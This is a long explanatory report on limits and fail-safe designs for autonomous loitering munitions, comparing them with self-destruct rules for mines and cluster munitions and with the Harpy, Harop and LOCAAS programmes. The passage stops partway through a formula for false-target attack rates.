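# Operational Limits and Fail-Safe Designs for Autonomous Loitering Munitions

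## Loitering munitions, and what can be limited

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle over an area for minutes or hours while an operator or its own sensors search for a target. It then dives on the target and destroys itself in the attack, as a missile does. Newspapers often call it a kamikaze drone. Israeli companies began developing loitering munitions in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Since the early 2010s, manufacturers have concentrated on smaller models for infantry and special forces, and armies have used them in Libya, in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, and on a larger scale in Ukraine. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) cites an estimate that the number of states producing them rose from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022.

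Loitering munitions are useful because they can wait for a target, but this also makes them hard to regulate. A gunner chooses where a shell should land, while someone who launches a loitering munition may know only what kind of object it should hit and roughly where it will search. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, Kelsey Atherton compares the HARM, a homing missile for attacking radars, with Harpy, an early Israeli loitering munition with the same job. The HARM has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation, while Harpy can search for two and a half hours. Atherton likens the weapon to an airborne mine, an explosive placed in an environment to go off when its sensors detect the right signal. The comparison is imperfect because a mine can lie in the ground for decades, while an aircraft has to come down.

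Writers also disagree about what counts as a loitering munition. Atherton uses the definition in Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, under which a loitering munition finds and attacks targets on its own and no human can intervene. Bode and Watts include any expendable aircraft that can hover over, detect and crash into a target, even if an operator watches by video and approves the attack. Most weapons that manufacturers now sell as loitering munitions fit only the wider definition, so readers cannot infer from the name whether a person or the weapon picks the target.

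### The parts

The airframes of radar-hunting models can weigh more than 100 kg, while those of many newer models weigh around 10 kg. Crews usually launch the heavy types from a rail catapult on a vehicle. Lighter ones launch from a tube with their wings folded, and a few have rotors and take off vertically, which makes them slower and reduces their payload but lets them hover between buildings. Most loitering munitions carry a satellite-navigation receiver, which an enemy can jam or feed with false signals.

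Most models have a daylight camera and an infrared camera. Radar hunters have a seeker that detects radio emissions, either in addition to the cameras or in place of them. A radio data link carries images to the operator and commands to the munition, and in small tactical types it generally needs a clear line of sight. The ground station, usually a rugged laptop or tablet, shows the aircraft's position, height, speed and video. The operator uses it to plan a route, take manual control or select a target. On many models, the operator selects a place on the screen and the autopilot flies the aircraft.

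The warhead largely determines what the weapon is for. Fragmentation warheads throw out metal splinters and are the usual choice for anti-personnel weapons, which are designed or used to target people directly. Armour-piercing warheads suit anti-materiel attacks, which are attacks on objects such as tanks. Some models, such as the Polish Warmate, accept either an anti-personnel or an anti-tank warhead, so an army can change the weapon's purpose without changing the aircraft. On the Israeli Spike Firefly, the operator can replace the warhead with a second battery, which doubles the flight time from 15 to 30 minutes and lets the munition be used for reconnaissance.

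### From launch to strike

Bode and Watts divide a mission into launch, navigation, loitering and attack. The Battlehawk, an American model that the US Army tested but did not select, shows what a person does at each stage. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, reconstruct the sequence from the maker's promotional material. The operator selects the area over which the aircraft will loiter and launches it from a tube. The aircraft flies a pre-programmed path. When the operator sees something to attack, they designate it on the screen, arm the warhead and order the strike. The aircraft then dives under terminal guidance, the onboard tracking that keeps it on a target during the final approach, even if the target moves. The operator can still cancel the attack, which soldiers call a wave-off.

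The operator of the larger Israeli Harop can choose the loitering area, inspect the target by video and wave off the attack, and can also move the aircraft to a different area in mid-flight. After a wave-off, the same Harop can attack again.

Before launching a loitering munition, a person can set its route, area, duration and kind of target. After launch, a person can redirect it or approve or cancel an attack only while the data link works. If the link fails, the settings made before launch are the only human control left, and much of the debate over these weapons is about how good those settings have to be.

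### Who decides on the strike

There are three basic arrangements for human control over strikes. In the first, human authorisation, a person must approve each strike; manufacturers advertise this as having a "human in the loop". In the second, the weapon may strike unless a person supervising it intervenes (a "human on the loop"). In the third, nobody can intervene after activation, because the designers provided no means or the link is down.

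The legal debate mainly distinguishes weapons that need human approval to strike from all others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, position paper, December 2025). Under this definition, a weapon that strikes by itself is autonomous even if a person supervises it, but one that only navigates by itself, or stays locked on a target that a person has chosen, is not. The ICRC also reports that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons now in use and can intervene in real time. Typical examples are the guns and interceptors that protect ships and vehicles against incoming missiles. Because a loitering munition moves, it is harder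 to supervise than these systems.

Whether a human must approve a strike often depends on software and circumstance. Bode and Watts argue that many loitering munitions sold with a human in the loop have a latent ability to find and strike targets without one, though they could not establish whether any army uses it. They also doubt that human approval is always a meaningful check, because an operator under fire, with seconds to judge a target proposed by the software, may simply accept it. Their evidence for this comes from air-defence crews, including those of the American Patriot batteries that hit friendly forces in Iraq in 2003, so the concern is well founded but not yet confirmed for loitering munitions. It grows as each operator controls more munitions, and the maker of the Warmate claims that one operator can control ten at once.

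However, Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, whose earlier study Bode and Watts cite, suggest that the ability to loiter may help soldiers tell combatants from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets or small missiles. A mortar crew cannot call back a round if a child walks into the street. Their argument seems right for a munition with a working camera and link and an attentive operator, but it does not support using one that strikes whatever matches a stored pattern. Bode and Watts's objection that nobody can say in advance where such a strike will fall applies mainly to that second kind of munition.

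### What the law requires of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, contains three rules that bear on every strike.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering are also protected from attack.

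*Proportionality.* An attack is unlawful if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to make this judgement before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable.

The principle of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

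An operator who approves each strike can apply these rules to a particular vehicle on a particular road. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The ICRC concludes that the user must judge every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and for the whole period in which the weapon is active. The user can do this only if the range of possible strikes is small. States do not all agree on the premises, such as when an "attack" by such a weapon begins, but under most readings, the wider the weapon's settings, the less the person launching it can foresee.

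### Four things to limit

*Time* is the simplest setting. It limits how long the munition may search and strike, and the limit can be much shorter than the battery or fuel would allow. A short limit leaves less time for a bus to arrive or a unit to surrender after the operator last looked.

*Area* is the ground over which the munition may search and strike. Designers can enforce it with a geofence, a boundary stored in the aircraft that triggers a set response when the aircraft crosses it or is predicted to cross it. A timer alone limits area only loosely. In still air, an aircraft flying at speed *v* for time *t* can get no further than *vt* from its launch point, so the ground within reach is at most π(*vt*)², and doubling the flight time quadruples it. At an assumed 100 km/h, the aircraft can reach 25 km in any direction in a quarter of an hour, a circle of nearly 2,000 square km.

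Limits on *type of target* restrict what may trigger a strike. An autonomous munition uses a target profile, the sensor pattern it treats as a target, such as a shape, heat signature or radar emission. Some profiles match objects that are nearly always lawful to attack, such as tanks and military radars, which are military objectives by nature. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, and may stop being so within an hour. The ICRC gives the example of an ordinary utility truck that soldiers have taken over. A profile based on shape cannot distinguish that truck from one of the same shape that civilians may be driving to flee the battle.

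*Behaviour without a link* may be the setting operators need most, though it is the last one they notice. The lost-link rule determines what the munition does when its data link fails. It can continue the mission, wait for the signal to come back, return, or end the mission. A design is fail-safe if a fault leaves the weapon in its least dangerous state, but for an armed aircraft it is not obvious which state that is. If the munition continues, nobody can cancel the strike. If it returns, it carries a warhead back towards the people who launched it, and if it ends the mission, the warhead falls on whatever is below.

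How a munition destroys or disables itself affects the danger it leaves behind. Self-destruction is automatic destruction by a built-in mechanism, usually an explosion, which leaves no live warhead but endangers anyone close by. In self-neutralisation, a built-in mechanism makes the munition inoperable without destroying it, so someone still has to clear the explosive. In self-deactivation, the munition becomes inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. Because this requires no separate mechanism, it is a natural backup for the other two, though a slow one. An aircraft that has run out of power can no longer loiter, but its fuze may still work. These terms also appear in older rules on mines, including a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed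 autonomous weapons in Geneva.

### The market in 2023

Bode and Watts's catalogue gives an idea of how wide the settings could be on existing weapons. It covers 24 loitering munitions from manufacturers in 10 countries, with Israel (eight) and the United States (four) the best represented. Bode and Watts chose them to include established producers, newer ones and models that had been used in combat, and they kept a few that never entered service. They left out Iranian designs such as the Shahed 136, partly because it is doubtful whether these are loitering munitions. Because the sample is not random, its proportions do not carry over to the whole market.

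The catalogue lists public information about each model's range, sensors, warhead and automatic functions. Its main sources were manufacturers and defence ministries, followed by the press, other catalogues and social media. None of the information comes from direct observation of the weapons in use. Manufacturers have reasons to boast about autonomy to customers and to play it down before the United Nations, and the catalogue describes its own entries as indicative.

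Of the 24 munitions in the catalogue, three are meant mainly for use against radars, eight against armour and 13 against people and light vehicles. All seem to have some automatic navigation. Makers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly let the operator abort an attack. At least eight appear to have software that recognises targets or objects.

In a June 2023 summary for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts counted 14 of the 24 models with anti-personnel target profiles and 18 that manufacturers advertise for use in populated areas. In the full report, the 14 are the models that can carry a fragmentation warhead, whether or not their software can recognize targets. Only five of them are also among the eight with target recognition, and even for these five the public record does not show that the software picks out people. The figure of 18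 is based on sales material, so it indicates where manufacturers expect armies to fight, not how often armies have used these weapons in towns.

According to the same summary, anti-personnel models can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have a range of 5 to 50 km. Six hours may be too high, since the only model that the report credits with that flight time, the American Phoenix Ghost, appears in the catalogue as an anti-armour weapon. A circle with a radius of 5 km covers about 79 square km, the size of a large town, while a radius of 50 km gives about 7,850 square km, roughly five times the area of Greater London. An operator will normally assign a much smaller search area, but without a geofence or some other restriction, only the aircraft's performance limits the area it can cover.

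All of this describes the situation in the spring of 2023. The *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* was still listed as version 1 in its public record in April 2026, and the catalogue predates weapons such as the Russian V2U, described in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Individual models have also gained range. NextGen Defense reported that the American manufacturer Teledyne FLIR presented a new version of its Rogue 1 in 2026 with a range of 20 km, up from 10 km, which increases the area within reach from about 314 square km to about 1,257.

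## Mines and submunitions that must disarm themselves

Weapons that wait for a target long predate loitering munitions, as do rules on what such weapons must do once nobody controls them. The ICRC describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the presence or touch of a person, vehicle or ship sets them off without further human decision. Treaties of 1907, 1996 and 2008 require some mines and similar weapons to become harmless by themselves. These treaties are the closest thing in existing law to a fail-safe standard for loitering munitions, and deminers have since learned how well some of the self-disarming mechanisms work in war.

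### One hour adrift

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 covers contact mines at sea, which explode when a ship strikes them. Its first article bars states from laying unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target.

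The rule on unanchored mines is in effect a lost-link rule with a timer. The hour starts when control ends, which may be well after the mine enters the water. The torpedo rule is even more relevant to loitering munitions because it covers a weapon that moves under its own power and has failed to hit anything. The convention prescribes no mechanism and no failure rate. It is vaguer still about mines that stay at anchor. States must do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time" and must warn shipowners of the danger zones when they stop watching the mines.

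The convention also had large gaps. States whose mines could not yet meet the standard only had to convert them as soon as possible, and the rules applied only if every state in the war was a party to the convention. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty's history, the convention has never strictly applied in any war and does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism or noise. The study nevertheless credits the convention with shaping the customary law on sea mines.

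### Thirty days, then 120

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), the CCW's protocol on landmines, sets its strictest technical rules for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which artillery or aircraft scatter over the ground. Manufacturers must design and build these mines so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature so that, with both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 can still function as a mine 120 days after landing.

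If an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them arm, at most 1,000 may fail to self-destruct by day 30, and at most 10 may still work on day 120. If exactly 1,000 fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them, or 99%.

More generally, let *f* be the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and *g* the share of those failures that also fail to self-deactivate. The protocol requires *f* ≤ 0.1 and *f* × *g* ≤ 0.001. The more reliable the self-destruct mechanism is, the less reliable the backup needs to be. If only 1% of mines fail to self-destruct, a backup that works nine times in ten is enough. But *g* is a rate among mines that have already failed to self-destruct, so the two mechanisms must not be vulnerable to the same fault. If a single fault disabled both in one mine out of 500 and left the mine able to explode, 20 of the 10,000 would still work after 120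 days, twice the limit.

A battery that the fuze needs in order to fire avoids this problem, because it runs down whether or not the timer has failed.

The figures cover only activated mines, so they exclude any mine that never armed, even though it is full of explosive. A mine with a dead battery meets the limits because it no longer functions as a mine. All 10,000 may be live for most of the first month. The limits apply to how mines are designed and built, and no inspectors count what remains in the field. Instead, states report to one another and consult.

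The rules for other mines are less strict. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same figures unless the army marks, fences and monitors the area to keep civilians out, and clears the mines before it leaves. An army that loses the area to an enemy attack is excused. Scattered anti-vehicle mines have no percentages to meet. They need self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and should stop working once they no longer serve their military purpose. States could also delay compliance for existing stocks of anti-personnel mines for up to nine years after the protocol came into force.

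### What deminers found in Kuwait

The best public evidence on self-destructing mines comes from the 1991 Gulf War. *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examines the roughly 118,000 scatterable mines that American forces recorded using. The mines predate the 1996 protocol but had both mechanisms it requires.

An Army field manual that GAO quotes describes how these mines work. Each mine must receive two arming signals at launch. One is usually physical, such as spin. The other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct clock, so a mine that arms as designed has its clock running. After landing, the mine tests its own circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail this test and destroy themselves immediately, which makes the test a true fail-safe. The rest stay active for 80% to 100% of the set time, which is 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days for most systems.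 If self-destruction fails, the battery should be dead within 120 days.

The Pentagon put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99%, so about 12 of the 118,000 mines should have failed. A contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven battlefield sectors reported finding 1,977 failed mines.

In its reply to a draft of the report, the Department of Defense objected that the contractor had misidentified ordnance. Its best example was an anti-tank mine. The contractor counted 746 of them, but American forces had fired only 432. GAO answered that the department had supplied no figures of its own, and that the Pentagon's manager for mines had visited the clearance and thought the contractor's work thorough and accurate. Excluding the 746 still leaves 1,231 mines in the count, about 1% of all those that American forces reported using and roughly 100 times the promised failure rate. Because the count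 covers only one sector, the true rate is at least that high unless the forces used many more mines than they recorded, which some Pentagon experts thought possible.

The mines might still have met the 1996 limits. The Army's 1998 manual gives a failure rate of 2 to 5% for self-destruction, which is 200 to 500 times the Pentagon's figure but well below the protocol's 10%. Nobody counted how many of the mines in Kuwait could still function after 120 days, so it is unknown whether they met the second limit. Former employees of the contractor told GAO that what they took to be American scatterable mines had exploded for no apparent reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. If they identified the mines correctly, the mines were still dangerous after their batteries had run down.

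The Pentagon's mine office reported that none of the almost 67,000 self-destructing mines tested at a proving ground over 14 years was left live. However, an Army study from July 2000 put the dud rate of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine above 7% with a short timer and above 10% with a long one. According to field manuals, the mines are less reliable on sand, vegetation, hillsides and snow.

Army units also drove into scattered minefields without knowing they existed, because neither the Air Force nor the Navy could accurately track where the minefields were or when they would expire. No fuze could solve this problem, but the 1996 protocol addresses it by requiring forces to record the location, number, type, and self-destruction times of scattered mines.

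### From restriction to ban

On 3 and 4 December 1997, 19 months after states agreed the protocol, 122 countries signed a treaty banning all anti-personnel mines, including those with timers. The ICRC says the change came because an overwhelming majority of states found restrictions insufficient to deal with the mines' indiscriminate effects.

The protocol's own rules help explain the ban on anti-personnel mines. Even a mine that works perfectly cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and the rules let it stay active for up to a month. If a mine has no timer, civilians depend on a fence and on troops who stay to watch it, which a retreating army may struggle to provide. A ban is also simpler to police, because an inspector who finds an anti-personnel mine in a depot does not need to know its failure rate. The ban left anti-vehicle mines legal, and the ICRC now cites that distinction in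 support of its proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. It argued that it still needed anti-personnel mines on the Korean peninsula, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. According to GAO's summary of American doctrine, mines protect positions, slow or redirect attackers and reduce the number of troops needed. Anti-personnel mines scattered among anti-tank mines also discourage enemy soldiers from clearing a path by hand.

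Timers strengthen this case considerably. A mine that blows itself up after four hours cannot maim anyone ten years later, and the army that scattered it can cross the ground the next day. The findings from Kuwait weaken the argument, but even a failure rate of several percent is far better than leaving every mine live for decades. However, a timer does not protect a civilian who walks into the minefield during those four hours, or during the 15 days of the longest setting. GAO also found that some American commanders were reluctant to use mines of any type where their own troops might have to pass.

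More recently, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the mine ban treaty, and Poland's withdrawal, the last, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). They cited growing military threats from Russia, Nation Thailand's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* reports. The Diplomatic Insight put the number of remaining parties at 162 in June 2026. Ukraine is still one of them but has announced it is suspending the treaty during the war, a suspension that Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual survey of mine use and casualties, considers unlawful. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again, according to the Arms Control Association.

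These five governments cited the growing danger from their neighbour, not the American argument that the mines have become safer. Any state that leaves the ban but stays in the 1996 protocol comes back under the protocol's limits. It may then scatter mines that meet the 30-day and 120-day figures, and it may lay mines with no timer behind a guarded fence. In 2025 mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the most since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of that toll to new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines.

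### Why the cluster convention has no failure rate

States faced the same choice between better mechanisms and a ban when they negotiated on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs called submunitions or bomblets. Many bomblets fail to explode on landing and then act much like mines. In 2007 some governments proposed exempting bomblets from a ban if they had self-destruct mechanisms or a failure rate below a set limit, such as 1%.

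Their model was the M85, which many regarded as the most reliable bomblet available. Britain had used it in Iraq in 2003 and Israel in Lebanon in 2006. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) surveyed strike sites in southern Lebanon and estimated that about 10% of the bomblets had failed, compared with claims of less than 1%. At the three sites with enough data for a firm figure, the rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. The estimate was conservative because it excluded cases in which a whole container had failed to open properly. Norway, which had launched the negotiations, paid for the study, so the sponsor was not neutral. Still, the evidence is detailed, and the examination of the duds explains how so many could fail.

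The M85 relied on the spin of its carrier shell to arm, and a stronger firing charge meant more spin and more duds. Ejection from the shell crushed some bomblets' fuzes. Other bomblets collided or lost the ribbon that should have unfurled in the air. If such damage stopped a bomblet from arming, neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct device could work. This shared weak point makes the self-destruct device a much less effective backup than its own failure rate suggests. Tests had largely missed the problem because testers fired onto hard ground, where the impact fuze usually worked and the self-destruct device was rarely needed. Some manufacturers counted only "hazardous" duds, meaning armed ones, but King and colleagues reported that rough handling could arm an unarmed M85 and then set it off.

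Self-destruction may still have helped. Norwegian People's Aid, the charity that published the study, estimates in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* a failure rate of at least 20% for the older American M42 and M46 bomblets, which have no self-destruct device. King and colleagues also found that the M85 did better than American types without self-destruction, but they could not say how much of the difference came from the device rather than from newer manufacture or better storage.

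Even a low failure rate leaves many duds when enough bomblets are fired. British forces fired about 100,000 M85 bomblets at Basra, and Norwegian People's Aid pointed out that a 1% failure rate would have left 1,000 duds there. The rate found in Lebanon would have left around 10,000.

The treaty that states adopted in May 2008 sets no maximum failure rate. The ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), a booklet edition of the text, gives five conditions for the exemption, and a weapon has to meet all of them:

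- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kg;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An inspector can check most of this by opening the weapon and reading its specifications, without test firings. The limit on numbers also means fewer duds when the electronics fail. The shells fired at Basra held about 50 bomblets each, so a 10% failure rate would leave about five duds per shell, while an exempt weapon with nine submunitions would leave fewer than one on average. The M85 fails the weight condition by a wide margin, since bomblets of its class weigh around 300 grams. The French "Ogre", a self-destructing bomblet packed 63 to a shell, also fails it by a wide margin, and France withdrew it from service in connection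 with signing the convention (Borrie, 2009, *Unacceptable Harm*).

The dispute over failure rates has nevertheless returned. Lithuania also gave notice in September 2024 that it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and Norwegian People's Aid has since reissued the M85 study. In its *Notice of Re-release*, the charity rejects the claim that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It adds that even at that rate, the cluster munitions used over southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left roughly 40,000 duds.

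### How far this carries over to a weapon that flies

None of these treaties covers an ordinary loitering munition. The 1996 protocol defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface. The 2008 convention covers weapons that release several submunitions, and most loitering munitions carry one warhead. A missile that released a dozen small loitering munitions, each under 20 kg, might count as a cluster munition, and it would exceed the limit of nine submunitions.

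The analogy is strongest at the moment of decision, because the user of either weapon has to judge its strikes in advance. The ICRC points out that the 1996 protocol applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone emplaces a mine, and argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon likewise begins at activation. The engineering lessons also apply to loitering munitions. Buyers should be wary of reliability figures from a proving ground and ask whether the crash that stops the self-destruct device would also stop its backup.

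Time limits written for mines do not suit loitering munitions, which come down within hours. A 30-day limit would not restrict them at all. The one-hour rule of 1907 is closer to the right scale, and it rightly counts from the loss of control, but an hour is still too long for a munition with a 15-minute battery.

The 1996 protocol protects civilians from working mines largely through fences, warning signs, guards and records, all of which depend on the weapon staying where the army put it. No army can fence all the ground within a loitering munition's reach, and deminers cannot locate the wreck from a record of the launch point. A mine that destroys itself on schedule does so in the minefield, but a loitering munition with the same timer explodes over whatever it is passing, so it needs a rule about where it may destroy itself as well as when.

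In other respects, a loitering munition has an advantage over a pressure mine, which reacts only to weight, because it can have a camera and an operator able to call off an attack. If the link fails and the target profile is crude, it loses that advantage and acts like a mine that can search for its victims.

The ICRC has already proposed a rule based on the 1996 text. It would require autonomous weapons that a user cannot supervise and switch off to have self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with self-deactivation as a backup, so that the weapon stops functioning when it no longer serves its military purpose. The wording follows the clause on anti-vehicle mines almost exactly but omits "to the extent feasible". Neither text sets percentages. States could add the figure of one in 1,000, but self-deactivation may not achieve it in a loitering munition, because a fuze that has its own power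 supply or fires mechanically on impact can still work after the aircraft's battery has run down.

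## Harpy and LOCAAS: search areas and flight times set before launch

Israel's Harpy, which several air forces own, searches for and attacks radars. The American LOCAAS was meant to do the same to vehicles, but the US Air Force cancelled it. Like mines, both weapons were designed to attack with nobody watching, so the crew could control them only by setting the search area, flight time and target profile before launch. Engineers who worked on weapons like LOCAAS also published formulas for how often such a weapon attacks the wrong target, and these apply to any munition that searches by itself.

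### Harpy

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes Harpy. In an article for Brookings, Kelsey Atherton traces the idea behind it to the "Wild Weasel" flights of the jet age, in which one aircraft provoked an air-defence radar into switching on so that others could find and attack it. A loitering munition does both jobs without risking a pilot.

The crew launches Harpy from a canister on a truck or ship. In flight, its anti-radiation seeker searches for radar signals. When the seeker identifies a known radar, the aircraft dives on the source. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget".

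IAI also advertises that a crew can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is. The crew therefore chooses an area, and the weapon selects which radar to attack. According to *Harpy lethal UAV*, an entry in Military Periscope's weapons database, several Harpies can cover one target area at once without overlapping. Neither IAI's brochure nor its product page explains how the crew enters the area's boundary, or whether anything on board keeps the aircraft inside it.

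They also do not cover what Harpy does if it finds no radar, so it is unclear whether the warhead is still armed when Harpy runs out of fuel and comes down.

Flight time has grown. Atherton gives a flight time of two and a half hours and a distance of more than 300 miles, which implies a speed of about 190 km/h. Palladyne AI, a vendor, now advertises missions of up to nine hours, including in places where satellite navigation does not work. At the same speed, an aircraft would cover more than 1,700 km in nine hours. The aircraft itself no longer limits the search much, though a crew can set a shorter one.

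It is hard to establish whether Harpy has ever attacked autonomously in war. Bode and Watts report that experts widely consider it an autonomous weapon, but that it is unclear whether any army has fielded such systems in an autonomous mode. IAI claims "unmatched mission success in combat" in its sales brochure but names no war, date or target. If Harpy has no other mode, every one of those successes was an autonomous attack, but nobody can check the claim.

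### What Harop changed

Harop, Harpy's successor, brought an operator back into the attack by adding a data link, a video feed and the option to wave off the attack. The camera also widened the range of targets. A radar crew can hide from Harpy by switching off its radar, but the radar remains visible to Harop's camera, as do missile launchers that never emit a signal.

Atherton puts Harop's flight time at up to six hours. A long flight is much less worrying for Harop than for Harpy when the link works, because the operator has looked at the target seconds before the strike. But this safeguard depends on the link, which an enemy can jam.

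IAI's later Mini Harpy combines Harpy's ability to lock on to radars with Harop's operator-guided camera attack, according to the defence publisher Janes, which quotes IAI as saying that the operator can stop an attack at any stage. IAI lists a flight time of at least 80 minutes, a range of 100 km and, "as an option", fully autonomous operation. The operator's veto therefore depends on which mode the crew selects, and an outsider cannot tell the mode by looking at the aircraft.

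The target profile has widened too. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), another brochure, advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets "of all types". Some of that may be sales exaggeration, but a weapon that does this with nobody in control lacks Harpy's main safeguard of attacking only things that emit radar-like signals.

### LOCAAS

*Lockheed Martin LOCAAS* (Parsch, 2006) describes the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) as a jet-powered munition that was 79 cm long, weighed 45 kg and flew at 370 km/h. It began as an anti-tank submunition for bombers, which Lockheed Martin developed into LOCAAS for the Air Force. Its laser radar (ladar) built a three-dimensional picture of the objects below, and its software compared their shapes with stored ones. The weapon also selected whether its warhead would form a long rod against thick armour, a slug from further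 away, or fragments against softer targets.

An aircraft would release LOCAAS, which would use satellite navigation to reach the start of a programmed search pattern. Barela (1996), in *Anti-armor Einstein*, an article for the Air Force's magazine, gives the pattern as 750 metres wide and 100 miles long. That is about 120 square km, close to the 33 square nautical miles (113 square km) in the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*. For the powered version, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Supplemental Information Annex* required a search rate of at least 4 square km a minute, a total search area of more than 50 square km and an endurance of at least 30 minutes. At the speed Parsch gives, LOCAAS would cover about 4.6 square km a minute along a 750-metre-wide strip.

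LOCAAS would therefore have searched more ground in half an hour than many slower munitions could in two hours. Under a rule that limits only flight time, a half-hour LOCAAS flight would count as modest, despite the area it covered.

If the weapon found no target, it was to destroy itself. Barela's source, the programme manager Kenneth Edwards, said this was to keep the enemy from getting the technology. He did not give the safety of people on the ground as a reason, and Barela mentions no rule about where the weapon could explode. Sycara and Scerri (2009), in *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams*, say only that the original LOCAAS flew its pattern until it located a target or ran out of fuel.

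The Air Force Research Laboratory's 1998 call for bids, *Powered Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (P-LOCAAS)*, required each test vehicle to carry a flight termination device to comply with flight-test safety rules. The notice classed the device as test equipment, like the telemetry, and allowed contractors to put it in the space meant for the warhead.

LOCAAS did well in the trials that the Air Force and Lockheed made public. Warwick reported in *Flight International* that an unpowered version, released 1.8 km away, picked out a Scud missile launcher from an array of tank targets. The laboratory's annex lists three planned guided flights for the powered version. Two would target Scud launchers among "confuser" vehicles, one with a bus also in the scene, and the third would target an air-defence radar. In each, the weapon might search up to 25 square km before reaching the target. Parsch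 dates the first complete test, with autonomous search and destruction of a target, to March 2003. By October 2005, Lockheed had counted five successful flights, one with a live warhead.

Five successes are encouraging signs for the airframe and seeker, but they are too few to establish a low error rate. To be 95% confident that the software misidentifies fewer than one in 100 non-target vehicles as targets, testers need about 300 encounters with similar vehicles and no mistakes. The laboratory planned to collect such data by flying the seeker on a crewed aircraft, and it kept the required scores in a classified annex. It also rated the seeker and its recognition software as the riskiest part of the programme.

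### The argument over a data link

The original LOCAAS had no link to an operator. Flight International's *LOCAAS seeks to add man-in-loop* reports that Air Force doubts about the accuracy and reliability of autonomous targeting led planners to add one in the next phase, which was to cost $13 million. Jack Cocchiarella, then the programme manager, said the Air Force was interested in what a link could offer for rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reports that LOCAAS had become the Air Force's top priority in armament development, but that its future might depend on having a person in the loop.

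Lockheed tested the link over the Eglin range in Florida on 21 October 2005. According to Space War's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005), the weapon was searching its planned area when an Air Force operator with a laptop redirected it by satellite to a moving vehicle elsewhere on the range. The operator could also send commands to break off or abort. The announcement does not report that anyone used them, so the test showed that a person could give the weapon a new target in flight, but not that a person could stop a bad attack in its last seconds.

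The link adds cost to a weapon that the Air Force wanted for about $33,000 apiece. Atherton also points out that requiring a person to approve targets undermines munitions built for places where the enemy jams communications. These objections have force, but the Air Force, the customer, had doubts about letting the software decide alone even though it wanted the weapon badly.

According to Parsch, the Air Force had not decided whether to buy LOCAAS as of September 2006. The public summary of Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records the cancellation but gives no date or reason, so it is not proof that the military rejected autonomous attack.

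### The false target attack rate

The laboratory's annex defines the false target attack rate, the measure that most worried the engineers, as the number of times the weapon wrongly declares an object to be a target, divided by the area it has searched. False targets include civilian vehicles, rocks and sheds that confuse the software, and military vehicles that are not on the list for that mission. Only some of the errors counted in the rate therefore affect civilians.

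Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, breaks the rate into two factors:

α = η × *p*

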